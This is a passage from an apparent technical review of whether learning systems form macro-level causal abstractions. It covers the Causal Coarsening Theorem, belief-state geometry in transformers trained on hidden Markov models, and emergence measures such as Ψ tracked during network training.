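The learners discussed so far keep distinctions that help them predict or earn rewards. An agent that wants to change something needs to know which distinctions make a difference when it intervenes. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) proves a theorem relating these two kinds of distinction.

In their example, a black-and-white image may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. Two hidden coin tosses decide which bars appear. The target behaviour T could be a neuron firing or a person pressing a button. The horizontal bar makes T more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on T, but the coin toss that produces it also makes T more likely.

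Suppose T has a probability of 0.1 when neither the horizontal bar nor the hidden cause is present, and that the hidden cause adds 0.3 and the horizontal bar adds 0.4. If an experimenter draws the image, the vertical bar is no longer evidence about the hidden coin, so the probability of T is an average over both results of that coin.

| Image | Probability of T when someone observes the image | Probability of T when an experimenter makes the image |
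|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Chalupka and colleagues group images in two ways. The observational partition puts two images together if T is equally likely after seeing either one, and the causal partition does so if T is equally likely after producing either one. Here the observational partition has four classes, while the causal partition has two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one. An agent needs all four observational classes to predict T from images that occur naturally, but only the two causal classes to influence T by changing the image.

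The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one. Observational classes may separate images that have the same effect, but they almost never group images that have different effects. In Cheryl's diary, for example, mornings with and without a banana form two observational classes but a single causal class.

Exceptions require an exact coincidence. Suppose the hidden cause and the horizontal bar each added 0.4 to the probability of T. T would then have probability 0.5 given either an image with only a vertical bar or one with only a horizontal bar, so observation would group the two images together. But making the first image would give T a probability of 0.3, and making the second would give it 0.7. The proof treats each possible set of probabilities as a point in a space. The theorem fails only at points that satisfy a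 particular polynomial equation, and together these points have zero volume, which is what "almost always" means here.

With limited data, probabilities that are nearly equal can cause the same trouble. If the two observed probabilities were 0.49 and 0.51, the theorem would hold, but a learner would need about 5,000 images of each kind before the difference reached two standard errors. A learner with less data might well group the two kinds together.

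An agent that knows the observational partition needs very few experiments. A ten-by-ten black-and-white image has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to test. The agent can instead test one image from each class and merge the classes that have the same effect. In the example, this takes four experiments.

Observation cannot replace those experiments, because the observed probabilities in the table would be the same if the vertical bar caused T and the horizontal bar only indicated a hidden cause. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* describes the main achievement of this work as showing that the causal grouping can almost always be learned from observational data. That claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that observation yields a grouping at least as fine as the causal one.

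*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) generalises the theorem to group the states of the effect as well as those of the cause, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

Chalupka and colleagues also trained a small network on images with the correct causal labels, then used it to alter images so as to add or remove the cause of T. At first, almost 40 per cent of the alterations failed. They checked the true effect of each altered image, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds, only about 6 per cent failed, and the network had learned to change the horizontal bar and ignore the vertical one. The network therefore needed training data on the effects of its own changes, as well as correct labels for naturally occurring images.

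The theorem lends some support to the view that agents learn macro-level causal models. It implies that an agent interested only in controlling T can almost always use a model at least as coarse as one for predicting T. But the theorem concerns a single effect of a single image. It does not show that the resulting groups are closed over time, and an agent that cares about many effects may have to keep many more distinctions.

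### How people choose a level of detail

Human learners face all of these limits at once. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) review research on how people learn causes and argue that people's methods suit agents that can act but have limited attention and memory.

Acting helps people rule out hidden common causes. Someone who suspects that another person controls both a switch and a light can flip the switch at an arbitrary moment and see whether the light responds. The test depends on the timing being arbitrary, because someone could still be misled if their urge to flip the switch had the same hidden cause as the light. Lange and Kording think it is reasonable to assume this is rare.

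They argue that people coarse-grain because the world has a hierarchical structure, people can attend to only a few things at a time, and their goals are coarse. For example, a person can predict how each of two colliding marbles will move, but when a bag of marbles spills, they predict how the pile as a whole will move. A hungry person wants to eat, and it usually matters little which food they choose.

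People also change how much detail they consider when their goals change. Someone planning a route can treat a bicycle as a single object that gets them across town. If the chain breaks, they need to think about links and sprockets, but only until it is fixed. Lange and Kording suggest that people draw on a much larger store of knowledge to build a causal model for each situation, with only as much detail as that situation requires.

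If this is right, looking for the one level an agent has learned could be a mistake. In the two-bit environment, a person could learn how both S and F behave, keep that knowledge in long-term memory, and use their limited attention to follow whichever bit mattered at the time. An experimenter who tested this person on only one task would find only one of the two models.

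## What transformers represent when the hidden structure of their data is known

If researchers generate a network's training data themselves, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would remember and compare it with what the network represents. An ideal predictor keeps every distinction that improves its forecasts, even slightly, and groups histories into one causal state only when they lead to the same forecasts. A network that is biased towards macro-level models beyond what prediction requires should therefore drop some distinctions that an ideal predictor would keep.

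Most of these experiments train small transformers on data from hidden Markov models. They build on a 2024 paper in which Shai and colleagues asked whether a transformer represents the ideal belief about the hidden state.

### A fractal predicted in advance

The main example is Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state or moves to another, then emits a symbol, usually the one that matches the state it is now in. Suppose it stays with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15, and that it emits the matching symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2.

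An observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is an A, the probabilities become 0.6 for the A-state and 0.2 for each of the others. The process may then move to another state, which changes the probabilities to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the next symbol is a B, the observer multiplies these by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, each state's chance of emitting a B, and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. If the symbols had come in the opposite order, the first two numbers would be swapped, so the observer can't just count how often each symbol has appeared.

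Every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that can follow an A form a smaller, distorted copy of the whole set, shifted towards the A-corner. Those that can follow a B and those that can follow a C form two more copies. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on, which makes the set a fractal.

Shai and colleagues worked out this fractal from the theory and then found it in the network. They used a linear probe to convert the 64 numbers in the final residual stream into a belief, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal, more sharply as training went on. The probe also worked when fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe had not simply forced the activations into the expected shape.

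The hidden chain in Mess3 has a macro-level that the network could have learned. The chance of moving to the C-state is 0.15 from both the A-state and the B-state, so the chain can be lumped by merging those two states. The network represented beliefs across the whole triangle, whereas a network that tracked only the merged chain would represent them along a line. Such a network couldn't tell whether an A or a B was more likely to come next, so the need to predict the next symbol is enough to explain why this one kept the detail.

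Mess3 is a weak test of anything beyond that, because the belief can be calculated from the correct next-symbol probabilities. If the A-state has probability p, the next symbol is A with probability 0.26 + 0.22p. Any network that gives the right probabilities for A, B and C must therefore contain the belief in some form.

### Distinctions that matter only later

A second process, Random-Random-XOR, is a better test. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. For an observer who knows where each triple starts, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer must remember it to predict the third. If the second bit is 1, for example, the third is 1 after a first bit of 0 and 0 after a first bit of 1.

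The observer also has to work out where each triple begins, which leads to 36 possible beliefs. Many of these give the same forecast for the next symbol. The network would merge beliefs that share a forecast if it grouped histories by that forecast alone, as the Othello and line-walking networks tended to group states by their legal next moves.

The network kept beliefs distinct even when they gave the same forecast for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of beliefs. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-symbol forecasts accounted for only 31 per cent. They explain that a predictor that merged beliefs with the same next-symbol forecast would eventually make worse predictions, like the observer who forgot the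 first bit.

This result counts against the idea that training leads to the simplest summary that works for the moment, but not against lossless coarse-graining, which an ideal predictor also carries out. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) gives a clear example of such coarse-graining, using data from repeated tosses of one of several biased coins. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, but the order of the tosses doesn't help predict later tosses, so the sequences fall into 11 predictive states, one for each possible number of heads.

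The probe found the beliefs in the final layer for Mess3, but for Random-Random-XOR it succeeded only when it read all the layers together. A network needs only its forecast for the next symbol by the final layer, so it can discard the other information in the beliefs before then. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that the representation a next-token predictor passes to its output stage need not be a belief state.

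A transformer also may not have to store these distinctions at all. An older theorem shows that a recurrent network must keep everything relevant to the whole future to predict each next symbol as well as possible. A transformer can reread the earlier symbols, and Shai and colleagues say the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They cite a transformer, built by hand, that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So good prediction did not require the linear beliefs that training produced in these networks. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

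### How attention approximates the update

Belief updating processes symbols one at a time, computing each belief from the previous one, whereas a transformer's attention processes all the earlier symbols at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this mismatch.

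They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only one the network had seen:

belief ≈ starting belief + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ × (correction for the symbol n places back)

Here x is the chance of moving to each of the other states. With the settings above, x is 0.15, so each correction is multiplied by 0.55 at every step. An A that has just appeared adds 0.27 to the probability of the A-state, and an A one place back adds 0.15.

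| Symbols seen | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| A many times | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The approximation becomes overconfident when many symbols agree. After attention, the network's representations form a fractal that resembles the approximation in the last column. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then bends this fractal into nearly the correct shape.

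The theory also predicted that the network would need two attention heads (units that each carry out one such weighted sum) when x is above 1/3. In that range, the process is less likely to stay in a state than to move to either one of the other two. An A is then evidence against the A-state one step later and for it two steps later, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce the alternation, but two can. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and made worse predictions, while networks with two heads learned the solution the theory predicted.

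The network loses accuracy at an intermediate stage, but this does not make that stage a macro-level model, because the error comes from treating the symbols as separate pieces of evidence, and the next stage repairs most of it. This account may not apply to many other processes. In Random-Random-XOR, no symbol on its own helps to predict any later one, so a sum of separate corrections would leave every forecast at one half.

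### Keeping the parts and losing the links

An environment with many parts is harder to represent because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes in parallel and encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 symbols. Nothing in the data marked a symbol as having five components. A belief over every combination of hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs, one for each process, need two each, or 10 in total.

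When the five processes were independent, the network learned a separate belief about each. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint belief over all the combinations would have needed 135. Learning separate beliefs loses no information, because together they determine the joint belief.

Separate beliefs about each part lose information when the parts are linked. Suppose two lights are either both on or both off, with equal probability. Each light is on with probability 1/2, and a predictor that stored only those two probabilities would assign 1/4 to each of the four combinations, including the two that never occur.

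In another experiment, the process no longer divided exactly into five parts. The networks still learned the separate beliefs first, which made them less accurate. They then gradually used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. Results were similar for larger networks, which could have represented the full joint belief from the start.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to providing evidence of a network dropping useful distinctions. It shows that training can lead a network to use a simpler description instead of a more accurate one. But the network did so only temporarily, and it left out only the correlations between parts. It still described each part in full, whereas a macro-level model would leave out detail within the parts.

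Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this work to a pair of simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. A transformer trained to predict both agents stored its beliefs about each in a separate part of the residual stream, and linear probes read them almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). To test whether the network uses these beliefs, they replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. Its predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied, although the replacement did not work well for some other processes. The network predicts the agents' behaviour but takes no actions itself.

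They show theoretically that coarse-graining the sequence can destroy the separation between the agents, so that a predictor needs more dimensions than it did for the detailed sequence. This is a problem for the view that coarse descriptions require fewer resources. Similarly, the observer who recorded only whether the four-state chain was in a1 needed four times as much memory as an observer of the exact states.

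### How small a distinction a network will learn

Prediction error alone can rule out some accounts of what a network has discarded. In the variant four-state chain, where the blocks are not quite closed, knowing the exact state rather than just the block lowers the best achievable error by about 0.06 bits per step. If a network saw the exact states but its forecasts depended only on the block, its average error would be at least that far above the minimum. A network with a smaller gap must be using some information about which state within the block it saw, even if a probe doesn't detect it.

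In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as the original experiment. Each had about 142,000 parameters and received new sequences at every step. The gap between the networks' prediction error and the ideal kept shrinking roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training reduced it by about the same factor. The error of a linear probe for the beliefs followed a similar pattern.

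The network kept improving, though more and more slowly, so there is no sign here that it stopped at a coarse model while further gains were possible.

The beliefs did not keep approaching the ideal, though. When Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million steps, the probe's error began to rise somewhere after 10 million, then apparently levelled off. He suggests that a finite network cannot represent the exact beliefs, so it converges on something slightly different. If it passes near the exact beliefs on the way, the probe's error will fall, rise a little and then stay constant. He proposed this after the error had started to rise and before it levelled off, so he predicted the levelling off. But when he fitted a simple model of this process to the data, the numbers did not match. He also stresses that he has shown only a correlation between the two trends, not that better beliefs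 cause better predictions.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* asks a different question, which is whether a network's activity can be summarised by a few discrete states that follow the same transition probabilities as the hidden process. Its single author, Abdullah X, refers to a submission but reports no acceptance, so the work may not have passed peer review. (The ICML machine-learning conference lists the paper by Farrugia-Roberts, also a single author, in its 2026 programme.)

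The experiment used hidden Markov models with four states, six symbols and the same transition probabilities in every setting. The symbols revealed the state clearly in the easy setting, less clearly in the medium one and hardly at all in the hard one. X trained five transformers in each setting, sorted their activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states and counted how often the network moved from one to another. The table gives the average distance between the recovered and true transition probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

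| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained network, states shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

Only the medium setting shows a clear effect of training. In that setting, replacing the activations with the average for a particular state also moved the output towards what that state would emit, reducing the divergence from 0.385 to 0.188. Using the average for a wrong state left the divergence at 0.394.

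The probes for beliefs explained between 78 and 93 per cent of the variation in the ideal beliefs, but they did about as well on untrained networks, and a probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better. For these processes, decoding the beliefs from a network is therefore no evidence that training put them there. The Mess3 experiment has stronger controls on this point, because its probe's error fell substantially during training.

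The two experiments also trained their networks for different lengths of time. X stopped training once a network's error was within 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the ideal, with a limit of 30 passes through 1,200 sequences, or about 150 updates. Farrugia-Roberts's runs used 10 million. Networks stopped this early could have ignored any distinction that lowered the error by less than 0.03 bits per symbol because they had not had time to learn it.

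In the hard setting, the symbols reveal so little about the hidden state that knowing it exactly would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always giving the symbols' overall frequencies. A network could have met the stopping rule without learning anything about the hidden states. The failure to recover transitions there therefore does not show that transformers abandon a discrete description when the evidence is poor.

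The method could not have detected a network that represented the hidden states at a coarser level, because it always tests for the correct number of states. A network that had merged two of the four states would only have received a worse score.

### When a macro-level representation would be a discovery

Earlier work had found transformers grouping different inputs together. In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) trained small transformers to fill in the hidden squares of a board containing simple objects, each made of several kinds of token. Partway through the network, tokens with related meanings, such as those from the same object, came to have similar representations. Manipulating these representations changed what the network filled in. But the grouping was temporary, because the network had to predict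 the exact token in each hidden square. It needed the object as a step towards that prediction and could not discard the detail.

*Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, an abstract from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, investigates the hypothesis that agents naturally learn abstractions aligned with the macro-level. It describes training a transformer on output sequences from a hidden Markov model with an adjustable degree of macro-structure, and tracking how abstractions developed in the residual stream. It reports that the network's representations and dynamics changed systematically as the degree of macro-structure varied.

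The evidence is preliminary. The abstract gives no figures and does not specify how the representations changed or whether the network lost any predictive accuracy. Also, the hypothesis is about agents that interact with a system, while the experiment used a transformer that only received sequences.

An experimenter might find that a network represents the block and nothing finer. How much this result would mean depends on what the outputs reveal. The four-state chain gives four cases, and the result could occur in each of them.

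| Chain | What the network sees | What an ideal predictor keeps | What finding only the block would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Noisy signs of the block | A belief about the block | Good prediction |
| Original | The exact state | The block | Good prediction |
| Variant | Noisy signs of the block | A belief about the block | Good prediction |
| Variant | The exact state | The exact state | A preference for the macro-level |

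In the first three cases, an ideal predictor would not track the distinction between a1 and a2 either. In the original chain, the distinction does not help predict what the network will see. In the variant it would help, but the network cannot infer it from noisy signs of the block, because the chain is equally likely to be in either state of its current block whatever signs came before. If strengthening the macro-structure made the network's representation more like the blocks, this might show only that the ideal representation had changed and the network was still predicting well. The hypothesis goes beyond ordinary prediction only in the fourth case, where a network that keeps just the block loses 0.06 bits per step. It is unclear from the abstract which case its model resembles.

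No published experiment appears to test the fourth case directly. On Mess3, networks with plenty of capacity kept learning finer distinctions for as long as training continued, which suggests that similar networks would do the same in such a test. A preference for macro-levels is more likely to appear in a network that cannot store everything. In 2024, Shai and colleagues noted that, for natural language or a realistic board game, the full belief would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network would therefore have to compress it, but they left open what information it would keep.

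Researchers have only begun to look at large language models in this way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search of these models for groups of features arranged like a triangle of beliefs or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Features can form this shape without encoding a belief, for example when each responds to a different range of a shared variable. Only one group passed both the prediction and intervention tests. Nobody knows the true hidden process behind natural language, so researchers cannot tell even from that group which distinctions the model has dropped.

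A decisive experiment would need a network with too little memory and a choice between two summaries that are equally good for prediction. The environment with a slow bit S and a fast bit F can provide that choice if we change how F behaves. S still flips with probability 0.1, but F now flips with probability 0.035 when S is 0 and 0.182 when S is 1. S is still a closed macro-level, while F is not because its chance of flipping depends on S. Each bit alone carries 0.53 bits of information about the next state of the environment, and each flips about once in ten steps, so F is no longer noticeably faster than S.

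The experimenters would train recurrent networks that see both bits but can carry only one bit of memory to the next step, where they have to predict the new state. An ordinary transformer would be unsuitable because it could reread the sequence. Both bits would be equally useful for prediction. If most of the networks kept S, however the experimenters encoded the bits in the input, that would be evidence that learning favours closed levels. If about half kept each bit, any macro-level representations found in other networks would probably be by-products of prediction.

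The experimenters could then measure how strong the preference is. If F flips with probability 0.02 or 0.16 instead, it carries 0.59 bits about the next state, and a network that kept S would lose 0.06 bits at every step. They could find the point at which the networks switch from S to F by making F gradually more informative. They could also extend the test from prediction to action by letting an agent set one of the bits and rewarding it equally for controlling either.

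## Whether macro-level structure forms during training

Another way to look for abstractions is to compute an emergence measure throughout a network's training and see whether it rises. Most such studies use Ψ or a related measure from integrated information decomposition (ΦID). The parts are the network's units, and the macro variable is a summary of their activity.

### Three variables spread over ten inputs

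Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict systems with three variables. One was the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection whose state follows a looping path that never exactly repeats. The set of states that a system settles into is called its attractor. At each step, they converted the three variables into ten numbers, each a different weighted sum of the three, and added noise. A random rotation in ten dimensions set the weights. The network received these ten numbers and had to predict the ten numbers for the next step.

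The inputs drive a reservoir of 500 units with fixed random connections. A small trainable layer, the bottleneck, reads the reservoir, and a final readout turns the bottleneck's activity into a prediction. Rajpal and Goodman trained the network on three systems under many rotations, then tested it on new rotations of those systems and on three new systems. It did about equally well on both tests. Without the bottleneck, the network fitted its training data but failed both tests.

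The macro-level view predicts that limited capacity pushes a network towards a compact, general model. This result is not good evidence for that, because the best bottleneck was ten units wide, the same width as the input and the output. A linear readout from 500 units to ten outputs can always be split into two linear steps with ten numbers in between, so a bottleneck of this width doesn't restrict the network's predictions. Its advantage must come from how training sets the weights. Narrower bottlenecks, which do limit the network, gave larger errors, as one would expect, because each rotation spreads the three variables over the ten outputs differently and one fixed readout has to serve all the rotations.

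Rajpal and Goodman also report that the bottleneck recovers the true state of the system. The three directions in which its activity varied most matched the system's three variables, after allowing for rotation and stretching, even for systems not in the training data. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the inputs are weighted sums of the same three variables. If the noise is small, the same analysis of the raw input would give a nearly perfect match without the network, so this world model is not "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense.

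The network's success on unfamiliar systems may also have a simple explanation, which is that it learned to predict that each change will roughly repeat the last one. This rule works for any smooth path, under any rotation, and all the systems change smoothly. In the comparison with and without a bottleneck, the network received 20 points in the time it took for a system's correlation with its own past to fall to 1/e, or about 0.37. For a sine wave sampled this finely, repeating the last change predicts the next value with an error of less than 0.4 per cent of the wave's amplitude. A network that had learned a similar rule could predict new systems as well as familiar ones without modelling the equations of either. Rajpal and Goodman say that their network cannot generate a continuing path from its own predictions, which would be surprising if it had learned the equations accurately.

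The environments also contain almost no useful detail for a macro-level model to leave out. The three variables are the full state of each system, and the other seven input dimensions hold only noise, which even an ideal predictor would ignore. In the two-chamber gas, by contrast, the molecule count leaves out most of what a detailed model could predict.

### A fall and a rise in Ψ

Rajpal and Goodman calculated Ψ using the bottleneck's three main directions as the macro variable and the 500 reservoir units as the parts. Over 100 training epochs, the prediction error fell steadily. Ψ fell at first, then rose to its highest value. It rose further when the task was harder.

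They also split Ψ into its two terms and compared each with the prediction error. Networks made smaller errors when the bottleneck's activity predicted its own future well. Among networks equal in this respect, those whose individual units carried less information about that future made smaller errors. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the best representations are predictable and widely distributed over the units. They leave open whether a network needs an emergent representation to generalise.

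They connect the fall and rise to grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise, so its error on new data stays high long after its training error has dropped. In their follow-up experiment with the same design, the errors on the training data, new rotations and new systems all fell steadily, so there was no sign in them of a separate period of memorisation, regardless of how Ψ changed.

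The reservoir's connections are fixed, so its response to a given input never changes during training. Ψ rises only because training changes how the bottleneck combines the units' activity into a summary.

The same paper describes a similar curve in rats. Eight rats learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped maze over eight sessions while researchers recorded neurons in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. For each session, Rajpal and Goodman trained a small network to predict a rat's position and velocity from the recorded neural activity, again through a bottleneck. Ψ fell over the early sessions and rose over the later ones.

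The bottleneck is part of the decoding network, though, so this curve describes a summary that an outsider can compute from the neurons, and the rat's brain may not use it. The error began to rise in the final sessions, after Ψ had already turned upwards, whereas the artificial network's error fell throughout.

### Networks with different fixed parameters

In their follow-up, *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman added controls and a second measure. They asked whether networks with different fixed parameters come to represent the environment in the same way. They varied five settings, such as how strongly the input drives the reservoir, by up to 30 per cent. Each of 20 ensembles contained 100 combinations of settings, and they trained each combination from four starting points, for a total of 8,000 networks.

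The new measure, Λ (lambda), compares two sources of information about a network's settings. One is a statistical summary of its reservoir activity. The other is a single number, the mutual information between the bottleneck's representation and the true state of the system. Then

Λ = 1 − (information about the settings in that number) / (information about the settings in the reservoir activity)

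Suppose the reservoir activity reveals 2 bits about the settings. If the quality of the bottleneck's encoding reveals 0.44 bits, Λ is 0.78, and if it reveals only 0.08 bits, Λ is 0.96. These are roughly the values of Λ before and after training.

Λ completed half its rise by about epoch 8. Ψ reached its minimum by about epoch 10, then did not complete half its rise until about epoch 40. Rajpal and Goodman suggest that training first makes the representation independent of the particular network, then builds task-specific structure on top.

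They tested this with networks that had no real task to learn. For some, they shuffled the target values within each sequence, and for others they took the targets from a different sequence.

| Training target | Λ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| The true next input | Rises from 0.78 to 0.96 | Falls, then rises |
| Shuffled, or from another sequence | Rises to about 0.85, then levels off | Falls and does not recover |

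The early changes in both measures therefore happen even when there is nothing to learn, while the later rise in Ψ happens only when the present input is related to the next one. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that Ψ responds to learning, because it shows that long training alone does not raise Ψ.

It is less clear that the rise shows an abstraction forming. Networks trained on the true target gained about 115 nats (166 bits) more in Ψ than the controls, and very little of this can come from the representation predicting itself better. For three numbers to carry 115 nats about their own next values, they would have to determine those values to within about two parts in 10¹⁷. Most of the difference must come from the terms for individual units and pairs of units. Compared with the controls, training on the real task mainly made the representation's future harder to predict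 from any one unit. This can happen when a representation becomes more distributed, even if it doesn't become any coarser.

Ψ also stayed negative throughout, as it usually does in large networks. Rajpal and Goodman used a correction from *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026), which adds back information shared by pairs of units but does not fully correct for information shared by larger groups. They therefore interpret only the changes in Ψ, and note that its trend depends on how often they sample the system.

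Λ also measures less than its interpretation suggests. It would not distinguish two networks that encode the true state equally well on average, even if one were more accurate about the first variable and the other about the second. Since Λ is already 0.78 before training, most of what it measures does not depend on learning. Rajpal and Goodman found that this starting value depends on how they summarise the reservoir, but the increase during training does not.

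### Agents that learn from reward

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Federico Pigozzi and Michael Levin studied agents that act on their environments and learn from rewards, unlike Rajpal and Goodman's networks, which only predict. They used six simulated environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. In each environment, they trained agents with two learning algorithms and two architectures, one with memory and one without, and ran each combination ten times. They paused each of the 240 runs at 21 points and recorded ten test episodes each time, for a total of 50,400 episodes.

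They measured causal emergence in a layer of 64 units between the agent's inputs and its choice of action. The full ΦID calculation is impossible for 64 parts, so they split the units into two groups, averaged the activity within each group, and treated the two averages as the only parts. Their score is the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling.

Averaging can erase macro-level variables. Suppose an agent represents the four-state chain with one unit that is on in block A and another that is on in block B. If the two units are in the same group, their average is the same in both blocks. This is likely, because the method tends to group closely related units.

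Pigozzi and Levin compared causal emergence with learning by describing how causal emergence varied, using features such as its trend and number of peaks. They found the direction of change in these features that accompanied higher reward, then measured how closely the overall change followed that direction. A score of 1 means the change followed it exactly, and −1 means the change went the opposite way.

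| Environment | Alignment with reward |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

An agent could score 1 whether its causal emergence rose or fell as its reward increased, because the direction comes from the data. Pigozzi and Levin removed steady trends over time from both quantities so that shared drift would not count as alignment. The scores were significantly higher than those for random projections, but not significantly different from those for standard measures of a network's activity, such as its entropy or average size. Step by step, alignment was close to zero in every environment. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that the negative score for Crafter may reflect the long period of exploration the game requires.

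The forecasts of final reward are more informative. Pigozzi and Levin trained a statistical model to predict an agent's final reward from measurements made during the first fifth of training. In all six environments, causal emergence gave better forecasts than the best single standard measure. All the standard measures together gave better forecasts than causal emergence in four environments, equally good ones in one and worse ones in one. Adding causal emergence to the full set improved the forecasts in three environments and made no significant difference in the other three.

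So causal emergence contains some information that the standard measures lack, at least in half of the environments. It is unclear why. The 40 runs in each environment used different algorithms and architectures, so a measure might predict reward partly because it correlates with the algorithm an agent used. Pigozzi and Levin say that their results cannot establish whether causal emergence drives learning. They plan to test this by intervening on causal emergence. They also plan to study agents with explicit world models and the interaction between agent and environment.

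### Emergence in other trained networks

Researchers have found links between learning and similar measures in several other kinds of network. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information in the connections between adjacent layers. Their networks were very small and learned either to classify irises from four measurements or to recognise handwritten digits shrunk to 25 pixels.

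Effective information changed most when the networks' errors were falling fastest, and was mostly flat once the networks had begun to overfit their training data. In many layers it first rose, as individual connections became better at transmitting changes, and then fell, as the effects of different connections increasingly overlapped. Mattsson and colleagues compared layers with each other rather than a macro-level with a micro-level, so these results concern the strength of the connections and do not test for causal emergence.

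In *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024, published in *Patterns* in 2026), Tolle, Luppi and colleagues measured causal emergence (Ψ) in reservoirs that forecast the Lorenz system and five others. The reservoirs had 100 units, connected like regions of the human brain. Unlike Rajpal and Goodman's network, they took their own predictions as input for 1,000 steps. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the reservoirs' settings over 3,000 generations. Selecting for accurate forecasts raised Ψ, and selecting for high Ψ made the forecasts more accurate.

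The macro variable here was the network's forecast, which often had a positive Ψ. Across the six systems, forecasts with a positive Ψ typically succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. When Tolle and colleagues shuffled the weights of a trained readout, Ψ fell sharply and the forecasts got worse. The emergent information was therefore probably relevant to the task, not just a result of the forecast changing slowly.

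The second half of the evolutionary result is less surprising because every reservoir had a readout trained to predict its environment, so selection for Ψ acted on networks that had already learned from the environment. Tolle and colleagues acknowledge that some hidden variable could affect both Ψ and accuracy. Selecting for Ψ also occasionally increased error sharply, especially when Ψ exceeded the levels found in the reservoirs selected for accuracy.

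There is similar evidence from large language models. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded how strongly each attention head responded as a model wrote 100 tokens. They applied ΦID to pairs of heads and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. The most synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B, a model with published snapshots from throughout its training, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

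Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on the networks, which most of this research did not do. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads did. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only the more synergistic half of the heads with reinforcement learning produced larger gains than training a random half or the redundant half. The choice of heads made no difference when the model learned from worked examples instead.

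These interventions suggest that the synergistic heads are important, but their position may explain some of the effect. Randomly chosen heads come from every layer, whereas the synergistic ones are concentrated in the middle, where much of the high-level computation probably takes place. The measure also uses only the size of each head's output, not its content, so it could not distinguish a head that tracked the topic of a conversation from one that tracked the spelling of the last word if their outputs varied in size in the same way.

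### From a network's activity to its environment

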